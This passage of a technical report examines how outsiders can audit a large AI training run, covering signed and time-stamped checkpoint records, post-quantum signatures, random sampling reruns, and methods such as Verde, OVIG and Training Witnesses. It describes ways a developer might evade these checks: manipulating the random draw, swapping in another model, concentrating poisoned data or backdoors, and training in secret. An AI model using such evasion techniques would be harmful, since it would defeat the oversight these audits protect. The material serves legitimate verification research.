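The example cluster could easily handle the extra data. If a host and its eight GPUs used ML-DSA-87 for every report and certificate, the signatures and public keys would total about 350 kilobytes. Checking all 2,000 hosts after each of the run's roughly 860 interruptions would add about 600 gigabytes, a tenth the size of one checkpoint.

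Computing time is less certain. *AMORT-V1* (2026) studies the overhead of repeated post-quantum attestation in industrial controllers, which have to produce evidence often, but measurements on such devices don't transfer directly to a training host. A server processor makes an ML-DSA signature in a fraction of a millisecond, and at that speed signing would barely add to the 1.16 seconds that attestation takes now. AMD's security processor, a small ARM Cortex-A5, is much slower. An SLH-DSA-128s signature takes 1.4 seconds on a server processor and could take far longer on AMD's chip. ML-DSA is therefore more practical for frequent attestation, and the developer can still protect the archived statements with SLH-DSA.

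Until new chips arrive, the developer can get part of the benefit with existing ones. At the start of the run, each virtual machine creates an ML-DSA key pair and puts the hash of the public key in the 64-byte field of its statement. The auditor verifies and stores the statement while ECDSA signatures are still hard to forge. The virtual machine then also signs its hourly manifests with the ML-DSA key. If ECDSA is broken halfway through the run, the auditor can still trust the manifests from machines that haven't restarted. But the ML-DSA key is in the virtual machine's memory, so this doesn't protect against an owner with a memory probe.

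### What an auditor can add on site

Because attestation can't rule out physical tampering, an auditor who distrusts the owner needs some control over the hardware. Before the run starts, the auditor could count the GPUs, match each one to its certificate, inspect the memory slots and close the hosts with numbered seals. The auditor could also watch the racks through cameras that the auditor controls.

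Technicians can't replace a memory module without breaking the seal, so the auditor could require a witness or a recording for each repair and attest the machine again afterwards.

Surprise inspections of randomly chosen hosts would catch widespread tampering. If the owner had attached probes to 100 of the 2,000 hosts, opening 60 at random would have about a 95% chance of revealing at least one. If the owner had tampered with only one host, the same inspection would have a 3% chance of finding it. One stolen key may be enough to obtain the checkpoints' encryption key, so inspections protect the account of the run better than the secrecy of the model.

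The auditor can also measure things that don't depend on the chips' keys. At an assumed 700 watts each, 16,000 GPUs draw about 11 megawatts. An independent power meter would show if a large part of the cluster was idle while the owner claimed to be training on it, but not which model the GPUs were training. Equipment on the network links could record when checkpoints left the hosts and how large they were.

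An ordinary attestation statement also doesn't show where the machine is. Flashbots, which develops software for cryptocurrency networks, and Intel have each proposed protocols for proving that a machine belongs to an identified provider's data centre. Such proof is useful if the provider is independent of the AI developer, but much less so if the same company owns the cluster and the model.

A separate trusted chip could eventually check the GPU's work. *Application of Cryptographic Primitives in AI Accelerators* (Ganji, 2025) describes research on a secure processor that verifies short proofs from an AI chip, though its example is running a finished model rather than training one. For now, an auditor who doubts the owner's hardware can repeat parts of the training on machines the owner has never touched.

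## Signing and time-stamping data, code and checkpoints

An auditor who wants to repeat part of a training run needs the data, code, settings and starting checkpoint that the developer used, and some assurance that the developer hasn't replaced any of them since. The developer can provide that assurance by hashing each item during the run and giving the hashes to outsiders immediately. The record has to outlast the signature algorithms that protect it, because a regulator may ask for it ten years later.

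### Building the record during the run

The developer of the example run could proceed as follows:

1. Before the run, hash every data shard (a file with one slice of the training data), the training program, the settings, the random seeds and the rule that decides the order of the shards. Attach a long random value to the seeds first, because they are easy to guess. Join the hashes in a Merkle tree and publish the root, so that nobody can later choose data or seeds to suit the finished model.
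2. Every hour, have each of the 2,000 hosts hash its share of the new checkpoint before encrypting it.
3. Build a new Merkle tree over those 2,000 hashes, the list of shards used in that hour, any changes to the code or settings, and the previous root.
4. Sign the new root with ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, and send it to an append-only log that another organisation runs.
5. Store the log's proof that it contains the root beside the checkpoint.

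Each root covers the one before it, so the last one covers the whole run. If the developer later changed the list of shards for hour 700, that hour's root and the 1,700 after it would no longer match the log.

The record should include failures too. After each of the roughly 860 interruptions, an entry should identify the checkpoint that the hosts reloaded. If the engineers discard two days of training and return to an earlier checkpoint, those two days should stay in the record.

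The hosts hash the checkpoints before encrypting them because a hash of encrypted data is weaker evidence. *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)* (Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch, 2007), an internet standard for long-term evidence, warns that someone may be able to pick a different key that decrypts the same file to something else. A hash of the encrypted data would also stop matching if the developer later re-encrypted the archive.

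### How an append-only log works

An append-only log is a Merkle tree that grows only at the end. Suppose it has four entries with the hashes h₁ to h₄. Its root is

R₄ = H(H(h₁ ‖ h₂) ‖ H(h₃ ‖ h₄))

where H is SHA-256. After two more entries, the root is

R₆ = H(R₄ ‖ H(h₅ ‖ h₆))

An auditor who kept R₄ asks the log's operator for H(h₅ ‖ h₆), combines the two and compares the result with R₆. If the operator had altered or removed any of the first four entries, the values would differ. The operator signs each new root. (Log software calls a signed root a "checkpoint", which has nothing to do with a model checkpoint.)

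A dishonest operator could still show the auditor one tree and everyone else another. Transparency.dev's *TrustFabric and Post-Quantum* explains how independent witnesses prevent this. Each witness signs a new root only if it extends the last root that witness saw, and the auditor accepts a root only if enough witnesses have signed it. This protection would fail if an attacker could forge the witnesses' signatures.

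The designers of Sigsum, a small public log of this kind, assume that an attacker may control the signer's key, the log and a few of the witnesses. Each entry has a 32-byte hash of the data, a 32-byte hash of the signer's public key and a 64-byte signature. The entries for all 2,400 roots of the example run would total about 307 kilobytes. They reveal nothing about the model, but rivals could see when the run starts, pauses and ends. A developer who wants to hide this can ask the auditor and a few other outsiders to run a private log.

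The developer could also log two different records and later present the more convenient one. To prevent this, the auditor should agree with the developer on one log and one set of signing keys before the run, then read every entry signed with those keys.

### The OpenSSF model-signing format

After the run, the developer releases the model as a set of files, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces that the model processes. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has published a format for signing these files together. According to OpenSSF, the signer lists every file and its hash in a manifest, which can also include datasets, and signs the whole manifest once. The signature is in a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model. The project's software, *model-signing 1.1.1*, can sign with an ordinary key, a certificate,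 a hardware device that holds the key, or the Sigstore service.

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue this way since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. HiddenLayer, a security company that worked on the format, reports that Google's model-sharing site Kaggle is also adopting it.

NVIDIA tells users to download a model, its signature and the certificate for checking that signature from the same catalogue. An intruder who controlled the catalogue could replace all three, and the check would still succeed. Users should therefore keep a copy of the certificate from an earlier download or get it through another channel.

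### Sigstore's short-lived certificates

A company that signs with one key for years has to guard it for years. Sigstore, a free public service for signing software, avoids this by issuing a new certificate for every signature:

1. The signer logs in through an identity provider, such as Google or GitHub, and the signing program creates a new key pair.
2. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, certifies that the public key belongs to that account. The certificate expires after ten minutes, according to *Sigstore Deep Dive* (2026).
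3. The program signs the file's hash and sends the hash, signature and certificate to Sigstore's public log, Rekor.
4. Rekor returns a signed statement of when it received them, and the program deletes the private key.

Anyone who checks the file later compares the log's time with the certificate's ten-minute validity period. They must also specify whose signature they expect and which identity provider vouches for that person, as the commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* illustrate. The signer can monitor the log for signatures that someone else made in their name. Sigstore reports that the Python package index PyPI and the Java repository Maven Central use its system, so the developer of the example run can use it to check some of the training program's packages.

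Deleting the private key prevents its theft, but an attacker with a quantum computer could compute it from the public key in the log. The attacker would also need a log statement dated within the ten minutes the certificate is valid, but could forge one after breaking the key Rekor uses to sign log statements.

### Progress on post-quantum signatures

Sigstore's developers deliberately built the elliptic curve P-256 into most of the system. *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (Trail of Bits, 2026) explains that offering a choice of algorithms has often created security holes. For example, some programs that check login tokens read the algorithm from the token itself and accepted "none" as a valid value. Trail of Bits, a security company, has helped add a fixed list of approved algorithm combinations to Sigstore. The operator of each installation now decides which combinations to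 accept, and the signed data cannot affect that decision. Auditors should likewise agree on the algorithms before the training run.

| System | Post-quantum signatures in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sigstore's public service | Not yet; design under way |
| Private Sigstore installations | Possible for operators who add their own ML-DSA software |
| OpenSSF model signing | Uses Sigstore's file format, whose specification has included ML-DSA since 2025 |
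| NVIDIA's NGC catalogue | NVIDIA's description names no signature algorithm and no post-quantum plan |
| Logs built with the Tessera software | ML-DSA available, and some logs use it |
| Witnesses run by Tessera's developers | ML-DSA-44 on test servers |
| Sigsum | The 64-byte signature field is too small for ML-DSA |

Sigstore (2025) planned to wait for well-tested ML-DSA code in the standard library of Go, its programming language, before changing the public service. By July 2026, it had decided to keep an older version of its log as the default, partly so that users might have to adapt their software only once, when the post-quantum version arrives.

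Conner (2026) demonstrated several designs in *Quantum Proofing Sigstore*. The simplest adds ML-DSA signatures to the log alone. A forger could still fake certificates, but anyone who checked the log would see them. Adding ML-DSA to every certificate as well increases the size of the evidence for one signature from 6.5 to 43.6 kilobytes. Signing certificates in batches, with a Merkle tree over each batch, reduces this to 15.1 kilobytes, but signers have to wait for a batch to fill and everyone has to update their software.

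The choice of design matters less for a training record than for a busy public service, because even the largest version would take only 105 megabytes for 2,400 roots. None of the designs is enough for the record on its own. Conner describes every step of the batch design as protected, but his comparison lists the signature on the file itself as classical in all the designs, so the signer has to replace that signature separately. Blauzvern's *Simplicity through Transparency* describes a newer plan that reduces the evidence to little more than a signed log root.

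The developer of the example run can keep its own signing keys in hardware modules and use a log that already supports ML-DSA, without waiting for Sigstore. RFC 9964, a 2026 standard announced in Musings on Digital Identity's *Post-Quantum Signatures for JOSE and COSE* (2026), defines how to store ML-DSA signatures in two common record formats.

### Why a record may have to last ten years

Article 18 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to keep their technical documentation, quality-management documents and declaration of conformity for ten years after the system goes on the market. The duty starts on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

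The example run produces a general-purpose model, which isn't automatically high-risk. For such models, the European Commission's voluntary *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* asks signatories to keep earlier versions of the documentation, also for ten years after release. The documentation covers the training process, the data and the computing resources, according to the law firm Freshfields. Digital Policy Alert notes that companies must also ensure the integrity of the data.

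These periods apply to documents, not to checkpoints. Other periods are much shorter. For example, a high-risk system's automatic logs have to last only six months, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. Article 18 doesn't mention hashes or signatures, but if a regulator asks in 2036 whether the documentation describes the training data correctly, the developer will need evidence from the time of the run.

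Suppose the developer signs the record with ECDSA P-384 and releases the model on 1 July 2027. The ten years end on 1 July 2037. NIST's draft timetable, presented in March 2026 (Regenscheid, 2026), disallows RSA and elliptic-curve signatures after 2035, so the record would depend on a disallowed algorithm for its last 18 months. The developer should take the exact date from NIST's final guidance, published in October 2026. A company that builds the model into a recruitment system in 2029 would have to keep its own documents until 2039.

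NIST's date doesn't cancel old signatures or bind European regulators. Forging a signature could become possible before or after that date. Once signatures can be forged, the developer will need other evidence that the 2027 signature existed before then.

### Renewing a time stamp

A time stamp is evidence that a file existed by a certain date. The developer sends a hash of the file to a time-stamping authority, which adds the date and signs both. Many of these authorities still use RSA or elliptic curves, so even a record with post-quantum signatures may have a time stamp that a quantum computer could forge. "Evidence Record Syntax" (Gondrom et al., RFC 4998) describes how to cover the old time stamp with a stronger one before the old algorithm fails.

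On 1 July 2027, the developer hashes the final record and its signature, then hashes the two results together to get a single value, *g*. An authority that uses P-384 stamps it:

T₁ = (*g*, 1 July 2027, P-384 signature)

In 2030, the developer hashes T₁ and has the result stamped by an authority that uses SLH-DSA:

T₂ = (SHA-256(T₁), 1 July 2030, SLH-DSA signature)

In 2037, an auditor hashes the record and its signature and finds the result in T₁, then hashes T₁ and finds that result in T₂. The auditor then verifies T₂'s SLH-DSA signature, which is still secure in this example. T₂ shows that T₁ existed in 2030, when nobody could forge P-384 signatures, so T₁'s date of 2027 and the developer's own P-384 signature are both genuine. The auditor also needs the certificates behind T₁ and proof that nobody had revoked them, so the developer should store these inside T₁ before renewing it.

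This renewal takes seconds and adds a few kilobytes, because the developer doesn't have to open any checkpoints. If the hash function itself weakens, Gondrom and colleagues require the developer to hash every file again with a new function and have the results time-stamped together with the old evidence. At 500 megabytes a second per machine, hashing 13.6 petabytes takes less than four hours on 2,000 hosts but 315 days on one server, and the developer may no longer have the cluster when the hash function weakens. The developer also can't rehash files that it has deleted. It can avoid both problems by building a second Merkle tree with SHA-3 during the run, while the data is already in memory.

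Software for both kinds of renewal exists. Keyfactor reports that the cryptographic library Bouncy Castle has supported them since version 1.72.

### Renewing a day late

If forging P-384 signatures becomes possible on 1 March 2033 and the developer doesn't renew T₁ until 2 March, a forger could by then have written a different record, signed it with the developer's key and added a false T₁ dated 1 July 2027. The forger could also get a genuine new time stamp on 2 March. The two new stamps would show only that both records existed on that date. Both records fail the standard's check, because each time stamp must still be secure when the next one is made.

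The outcome is different if the developer published *g* widely in 2027. For example, the company Surety began printing a weekly hash of its customers' records in *The New York Times* in 1995. A SHA-256 hash takes only 64 characters to print, and a forger can't change library copies of the newspaper to match a false record. Software that follows the standard would still reject the late renewal, so the developer would have to persuade a regulator or court to accept the newspaper as evidence.

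| What the developer can show in 2037 | Renewed in time | A day late | A day late, but hash published in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The record existed in July 2027 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nobody has changed it | Since 2027 | Since 2 March 2033 | Since 2027 |
| The developer signed it | Yes | No | Yes, if the hash covers the signature |

The last row shows why it helps to hash the record and its signature together. A log can have the same effect as the newspaper if outsiders keep dated copies of its roots. If the only evidence is the log operator's own P-384 signature, the log fails at the same time as the time stamp. Eurasia Review's *When AI Accelerates Mathematics, Can Global Digital Trust Keep Up?* (2026) similarly warns about time stamps and archives that rely on the same vulnerable method as the record.

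The date of the break may not be publicly known. If a government had secretly learned to forge P-384 signatures in 2029, the renewal in 2030 would look valid but prove much less than it seemed to. The developer should therefore renew years before any official deadline. It would be safer still to get a hash-based time stamp alongside the ordinary one in 2027 and to publish the hash.

### What a signature doesn't show

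A valid signature shows who vouched for a file and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show that the data was clean, because a shard poisoned before signing still matches its hash. NVIDIA's example of a signed model is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature confirms which files NVIDIA published but doesn't show how Meta trained the model.

The record also can't reveal omissions, such as a dataset that the hosts read but the developer left off the hourly list. It doesn't prove that the training took place, because the developer could have hashed 2,400 files of made-up numbers. An auditor has to repeat some of the computation to test whether the training happened.

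Hourly logging makes it much harder to invent a false history afterwards. For example, a developer who decides in 2029 to hide a dataset would need a false record that matches hashes outsiders have held since 2027. But hourly logging doesn't prevent deception planned before the run, because the developer can log false entries from the first hour with genuine signatures and time stamps.

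## Auditing a training run by repeating parts of it

If a developer has logged false entries since the first hour, an auditor can expose them only by comparing the record with the computation it describes. Repeating the whole example run would take another 100 days on 16,000 GPUs, so most proposals have the auditor repeat a random sample of it.

### Commit first, then draw

The checkpoints divide the run into 2,400 one-hour segments. Each checkpoint ends one segment and starts the next, and the first segment starts from the model's initial random weights. The audit works as follows:

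1. The developer commits to the initial weights, every checkpoint, the code, the settings and the list of data for each hour.
2. Once the developer has committed to the last checkpoint, the auditor draws segments at random.
3. For each drawn segment, the developer hands over the starting checkpoint and the data. The auditor checks their hashes against the Merkle root and runs the hour again.
4. The auditor compares the result with the next committed checkpoint.

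If the developer knew the draw in advance, it could train only the drawn segments honestly and fill the rest of the record with invented numbers. Revealing the draw gradually is also risky if the number of drawn segments is fixed, because once they have all come up, the developer knows that nobody will check the rest (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues 2026, *SciCheck*). Revealing the draw only at the end avoids this, but the developer then has to store all 13.6 petabytes of checkpoints. *SciCheck* suggests checking each segment independently with a fixed probability instead, so that earlier draws don't help the developer predict later ones. With a probability of one in eight, the developer of the example run could soon delete about three quarters of its checkpoints.

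The developer must not be able to influence the draw either. If the auditor computed it from the Merkle root alone, a developer with 24 altered segments could change a meaningless byte, recompute the root and try again until the draw missed all 24. With 300 segments drawn, this would take about 25 attempts on average, which a laptop could finish in well under a second. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by hashing the developer's commitments together with a public random value that appears only after the developer has posted them.

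The auditor must also check that the segments form one continuous run and that the last checkpoint matches the released model. Otherwise the developer could commit to one run and release a model from another.

### The odds for 2,400 segments

Suppose the auditor reruns 300 segments, which takes 12.5% of the run's computing time. If the developer altered 24 segments, the chance that the auditor misses every one is

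(2100/2400) × (2099/2399) × … × (2077/2377) ≈ 0.04

The first fraction is the chance that one altered segment is among the 2,100 that the auditor doesn't rerun. The next is the same chance for another altered segment, given that the first wasn't rerun, and so on for all 24. The auditor therefore has about a 96% chance of catching at least one. If the developer altered only one segment, the chance is 12.5%.

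| Altered segments | 30 rerun (1.25% of the run) | 300 rerun (12.5%) | 1,200 rerun (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 5 | 6% | 49% | 97% |
| 24 | 26% | 96% | Over 99.9% |
| 240 | 96% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Rerunning 300 segments would occupy a cluster of the same size for 12.5 days. At the assumed $2 per GPU-hour, that costs $9.6 million, compared with about $77 million for the whole run. If an auditor only wants to rule out large-scale fabrication, 30 segments are enough and would cost less than $1 million.

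A single altered segment can still do great harm. For example, the developer could secretly train a different model elsewhere, swap it in at hour 1,000 and train honestly from then on. Only the segment containing the swap would fail a rerun. An hour is also long enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Research cited in *Training Witnesses* found that poisoning a language model takes a nearly constant number of documents, regardless of the model's size.

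The auditor can improve these odds by choosing some segments deliberately. Swapping in a different model would usually change the weights far more than an ordinary hour of training does. The auditor can find such jumps by comparing neighbouring checkpoints, without repeating any training, and then rerun the suspicious hours. A backdoor that changes the weights only slightly wouldn't stand out in this comparison.

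Shorter segments reduce the computing time needed to detect widespread cheating. If the developer saved a checkpoint every six minutes, rerunning 300 segments would take only 1.25% of the run's computing time and still have about a 95% chance of exposing a developer who altered 1% of the segments. But the checkpoints would take up 136 petabytes, and the chance of catching a single altered segment would fall to 1.25%.

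Nguyen and colleagues tested these odds on small neural networks by rerunning 10 segments from each training run. When the trainer had invented the last 10% of a run, at most 35% of the false runs should have passed in theory. In the tests, between 31% and 49% passed, depending on the type of network, and the highest figure was mostly due to an unlucky draw of segments. They caught every run in which the trainer had tampered with all the steps.

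They also tried to detect invented runs without rerunning anything, using statistics that the trainer reported, such as the size of the gradients. The detectors did little better than chance because the forger had copied the statistics from genuine training. These results support the case for rerunning segments, but the largest network tested had about 500,000 parameters, roughly 1/800,000 as many as the model in the example run.

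### Proof-of-learning

Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed this kind of audit for machine learning in 2021 and named it proof-of-learning. In their scheme, the trainer logs checkpoints and data, and the verifier reruns the segments where the weights changed most. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed that individual chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they hold, or a hash of it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that this could be feasible in one to five years.

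Also in 2023, Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed testing whether each checkpoint has memorised the data the model has supposedly just seen. This test can show that the developer used the declared data, but it can't reliably rule out additional data.

Other researchers soon found ways to forge proof-of-learning records with less computation than honest training takes. According to Su and colleagues, one weakness is that many checks reduce the difference between two checkpoints to a single distance and accept anything below a limit. The limit can't be zero, because even an honest rerun may not give exactly the same numbers.

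### Why GPUs give slightly different results

Computers store most numbers in training with a fixed number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the sum. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8 rounds to 101.

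A GPU splits a long sum among many processors. In some programs, each processor adds its part to the total as soon as it finishes, so the order of additions can change from one run to the next. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's technical report on a large model, traces most of the variation in training to the stage that computes the gradients. *DASH* (2026) reports differences of around 0.0001 between gradients from repeated runs of that stage, and none when the program fixed the order. Small differences can accumulate over thousands of training steps.

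Results can also depend on the type of GPU and on how the program divides the work. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that trained models gave identical results on NVIDIA GPUs unless the program added numbers in the order they arrived. But changing the number of inputs processed at once could change the result. The training record should therefore include the GPU model, the software versions and how the program divided the work among the 16,000 GPUs.

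An auditor who can reproduce every bit only has to compare two hashes. There are two main ways to achieve this.

**Reproducible arithmetic** fixes the order of operations. Each number in the result of a matrix multiplication is a separate sum, so a GPU can compute many of them at once, as long as it adds the terms within each sum in the same order every time. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) presents RepOps, a library that does this across different NVIDIA GPUs. With RepOps, training a language model with a billion parameters took 67% longer on an A100, a data-centre GPU, and 374% longer on the smaller T4.

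RepOps works only on a single GPU and with 32-bit numbers, whereas large runs use thousands of GPUs and mostly shorter numbers. DeepSeek claims to have made its training reproducible to the last bit with "minimal performance overhead", but gives no overall figure. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites a slowdown of about 20% in matrix multiplication for earlier programs that fix the order of operations, though these were designed for running finished models. DeepSeek mainly wanted easier debugging and consistent behaviour between training and use, so developers may adopt reproducible training even if no auditor asks for it.

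**Rounding records** let the auditor copy the developer's rounding decisions. The developer calculates with extra digits and then rounds. If one machine gets 2.4999 and another gets 2.5001, rounding to a whole number gives 2 on the first and 3 on the second. The developer records which way it rounded such borderline values, and the auditor rounds them the same way.

Megha Srivastava and colleagues proposed this method in 2024. According to Arun and colleagues, it made training 1.2 to 1.4 times slower and produced 18 megabytes of records per step for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. If the records grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a model as large as Meta's would produce about 5 gigabytes per step. The method fails if the two machines' results differ by more than the extra digits allow for.

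Exact reproduction also reduces the data the auditor has to receive. To check 300 segments, the auditor needs only the 300 starting checkpoints, which total 1.7 petabytes, because it can compare the results with the committed hashes. An auditor who accepts small differences also needs the checkpoints at the ends of the segments, which can double the total.

### Verde

Arun and colleagues, most of them from the company Gensyn, designed Verde for a client who gives the same training job to two or more companies. If the results differ, a referee with little computing power finds out who is wrong:

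1. The trainers send the hashes of their checkpoints, and the referee finds the last checkpoint on which they agree.
2. The trainers rerun the stretch after it and save checkpoints more often, until the referee has traced the disagreement to one training step.
3. The trainers send hashes of every operation in that step, such as each matrix multiplication. The referee finds the first operation where they differ and, if they disagree only about its result, computes it again.

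If the trainers save 100 checkpoints at each level of detail, they have to rerun less than 1.1% of the training. In the example run, the 2,400 hourly hashes would identify the disputed hour before anyone reran anything.

The referee always accepts the correct result if at least one trainer is honest, but accepts a wrong one if they all cheat. This guarantee doesn't depend on a random draw, so a single altered step is as easy to catch as a thousand. But the client has to pay for at least two complete runs, which would add $77 million in the example. Reproducible arithmetic also makes the runs slower.

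Verde's method of settling disputes would also be useful in a sampling audit. Suppose the auditor reruns hour 700 and reports a mismatch, but the developer insists that the auditor made a mistake. A referee could settle the dispute by repeating one operation, which doesn't require a cluster. This works only if the auditor's and developer's machines produce identical bits when both run the computation correctly, which RepOps doesn't yet achieve for training spread over several GPUs.

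### OVIG

OVIG allows for small differences. Su and colleagues designed it for companies that pay someone else to fine-tune a model. The customer fixes the starting model, data, settings and random seeds in advance. The provider trains the model, saves a checkpoint every few hundred or thousand steps, and posts the Merkle roots on a blockchain. A committee then reruns randomly chosen intervals between checkpoints.

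At the end of each interval, the committee has two versions of the weights, its own and the provider's. It computes the gradients for both on the same data and compares them one number at a time. It checks the whole range of differences, from the smallest to the largest, against limits set in advance. A single overall distance can hide a few large differences, but they appear at the top of this range. The team set the limits, which it triples for actual audits, by measuring how much honest reruns differed on ten types of GPU, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD.

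The team tested OVIG on a language model with 4 billion parameters and three smaller models for text or images. The simulated providers took shortcuts such as skipping a tenth of each batch of data, reusing old gradients or calculating with fewer digits. OVIG caught every altered interval that the committee reran.

In a harder test, the provider knew the limits and pushed the language model towards chosen wrong answers as strongly as it could without exceeding them. With no check, 86% of these attacks succeeded, while none succeeded against OVIG. A check based on a single distance stopped every attack on this model when the provider saved every step, but none when it saved only every 2,000 steps.

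OVIG added 14.3% to the computing time when a five-member committee reran 5% of the intervals. This figure comes from fine-tuning about 25 million of the language model's parameters, so it may not apply to training all 405 billion parameters of a much larger model.

An auditor must also expect false alarms. Before tripling the limits, the team found that up to 0.43% of honest steps failed the check. At that rate, about one of 300 honest segments would fail. With the tripled limits, no honest interval failed in the tests of shortcuts, but 1.1% failed when the team used limits set on one dataset to check training on another. The auditor should therefore rerun a failed segment a second time before anyone accuses the developer.

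OVIG relies on a deposit to deter cheating in the intervals that nobody reruns. The provider loses the deposit if it gets caught, so honest work should pay better. This reasoning makes sense for a provider that wants to save computing time, but is less convincing for a developer that wants to hide a backdoor in a widely used model, because nobody can say how large a deposit would outweigh the benefit. The scheme also needs an honest majority on the committee and gives the committee access to the data. It does not cover attacks that alter only the optimizer state, the running averages that training keeps alongside the weights.

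### Training Witnesses

Training Witnesses checks individual steps during training. A program on the developer's machines records each step in a chain of signed hashes. Each entry covers the data, the optimizer state and a compressed "sketch" of the weights before and after the step. Once the entry is made, the step may be selected at random, typically with a probability of 1%. The program repeats each selected step and compares the results. The same machine runs the same compiled program both times, so differences between GPUs matter much less.

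Hashing all the weights to record every step would be slow, so the program hashes a smaller sketch of them, made by multiplying each table of weights by a fixed, much narrower table. Someone could change the weights without changing the sketch, but almost any such change would have to affect many weights at once, which makes it easier to detect in other ways. The researchers tried to plant chosen behaviour in a model with 100 million parameters without changing the sketch, but the sketch detected every attempt.

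They trained models with between 100 million and 2 billion parameters. For the largest, on two GPUs, recording and checking increased training time by up to 19% and memory use by 11%. By repeating 1% of the training steps, the system caught nearly all attempts to add, remove or replace enough data to poison a model.

In those tests, the altered data was spread evenly over the run. If each step has a 1% chance of being repeated, altering 300 steps gives a 95% chance of detection, but altering one gives only a 1% chance. A developer who can concentrate the altered data in a few steps is much more likely to escape detection.

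The system also depends on a program that runs on the developer's own machines but that the developer must not be able to alter or copy. The theoretical version protects this program with a zero-knowledge proof system. The tested version only disguises the program's code and keys, a technique called white-box cryptography. Cryptographers broke the original white-box version of AES in 2004. An auditor who suspects the cluster's owner gets weaker protection from disguised code than from repeating segments on other machines.

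| Method | Who repeats the work | Largest model tested | Extra computing | What the auditor has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verde | A second trainer repeats everything | 1 billion parameters trained; 8 billion fine-tuned | At least one more full run | One honest trainer |
| OVIG | A committee repeats random intervals | 4 billion, with only a part trained | 14.3% with 5% of intervals rerun | Most of the committee and whoever set the limits |
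| Training Witnesses | The developer's machines repeat random steps | 2 billion | Up to 19% more training time | A disguised program on the developer's machines |

Nobody has shown that any of these methods works on a run with thousands of GPUs. For the example run, the most practical choice today is the basic sampling audit on independent machines, with reproducible training like DeepSeek's if the developer can manage it.

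### What the audit needs from cryptography

The sampling audit depends mainly on SHA-256 commitments, which should survive a quantum computer.

The random draw should also survive, but only if its source does. Some public randomness services, such as drand, derive each value from an elliptic-curve signature, and someone who broke the service's key could predict future draws. The auditor can avoid this by choosing a long random number before the run and sending the developer its hash. After the developer has committed to the last checkpoint, the auditor reveals the number and uses

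seed = SHA-256(auditor's number ‖ final root)

to select the segments. The developer can't predict the seed, and the auditor can't change the number to suit a particular root. If others suspect that the auditor might leak the number, they can each contribute one in the same way.

A large enough quantum computer could forge the elliptic-curve signatures that show who committed to a root. The auditor's report on the 300 segments therefore needs the same post-quantum signatures as the training record.

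Verde and OVIG use hashes in much the same way, though OVIG also needs the blockchain to show who posted a commitment and when. Training Witnesses relies more on signatures, because the verifier accepts the recorded checks without repeating them. Anyone who forged the key at the start of the chain could fake the whole record, including checks that never took place.

### Training that nobody declared

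Rerunning all 2,400 segments without a mismatch would prove only that the declared run produced the declared model. The developer could have trained another model on a different cluster, or fine-tuned a copy of this one after the run. The auditor can check that a released model matches the last checkpoint, but can't tell from the records of one run whether the developer is keeping another model secret.

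Researchers studying how states could verify agreements on AI have looked at this problem most closely. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the search for undeclared training into two tasks: accounting for all the computing in known data centres, and finding hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

For known data centres, inspectors could compare the declared work with the computing the machines could have done. The example cluster can supply 38.4 million GPU-hours in 100 days. If the declared run covers only 90 of those days, the developer has to account for the remaining 3.84 million GPU-hours. Power meters would show whether the GPUs were busy during the gap.

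Such measurements have limited precision. If the developer diverted 160 GPUs, 1% of the cluster, to a secret project, those GPUs would draw about 0.1 of the cluster's 11 megawatts, which ordinary variation could hide. Over 100 days, they would still supply 384,000 GPU-hours, which could be enough to fine-tune a model. A developer could also understate the efficiency of its declared program and use the spare capacity for something else. Baker and colleagues list how to estimate a program's best possible efficiency and expected power use among the unsolved problems.

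Network taps could provide more detail by copying the data passing between GPUs and checking whether it fits the declared training. Inspectors could add some versions to existing clusters, but the strongest would need redesigned hardware. Nobody has shown how to confirm from the traffic that a cluster ran only the declared work. Because the taps would handle valuable data, both sides would have to inspect and trust them.

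Finding hidden clusters depends more on counting chips and talking to people. Inspectors could compare the number of chips that manufacturers sold with the number in declared data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes also interviewing people such as researchers, hardware sellers and cooling technicians, since a large data centre needs many workers. It also suggests undercover operations against private groups that buy chips illegally, but notes that these probably wouldn't work against a state's own project.

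Baker and colleagues expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be the easiest measures to introduce, though it is unclear how well these would work if staff are loyal or frightened. They think it will probably remain possible to evade the technical measures until researchers make substantial progress. Their proposals cover only projects that use thousands of chips for months, so they would not cover a small secret fine-tuning job.

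The proposed agreement would also use firmware to report where chips are. These reports are only as reliable as the keys that protect them, so inspectors would still need to physically count the chips and use their own power meters.

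## Proving a training run with zero-knowledge proofs

An auditor who repeats part of a training run needs the developer's data and weights, and a cluster to run it on. A zero-knowledge proof would remove both needs. The developer, called the prover, computes a file showing that the weights came from the committed data and program. The auditor, called the verifier, checks the file on an ordinary computer and learns nothing else. But the largest networks of known size for which researchers have proved complete training steps are about 40,000 times smaller than the model in the example run.

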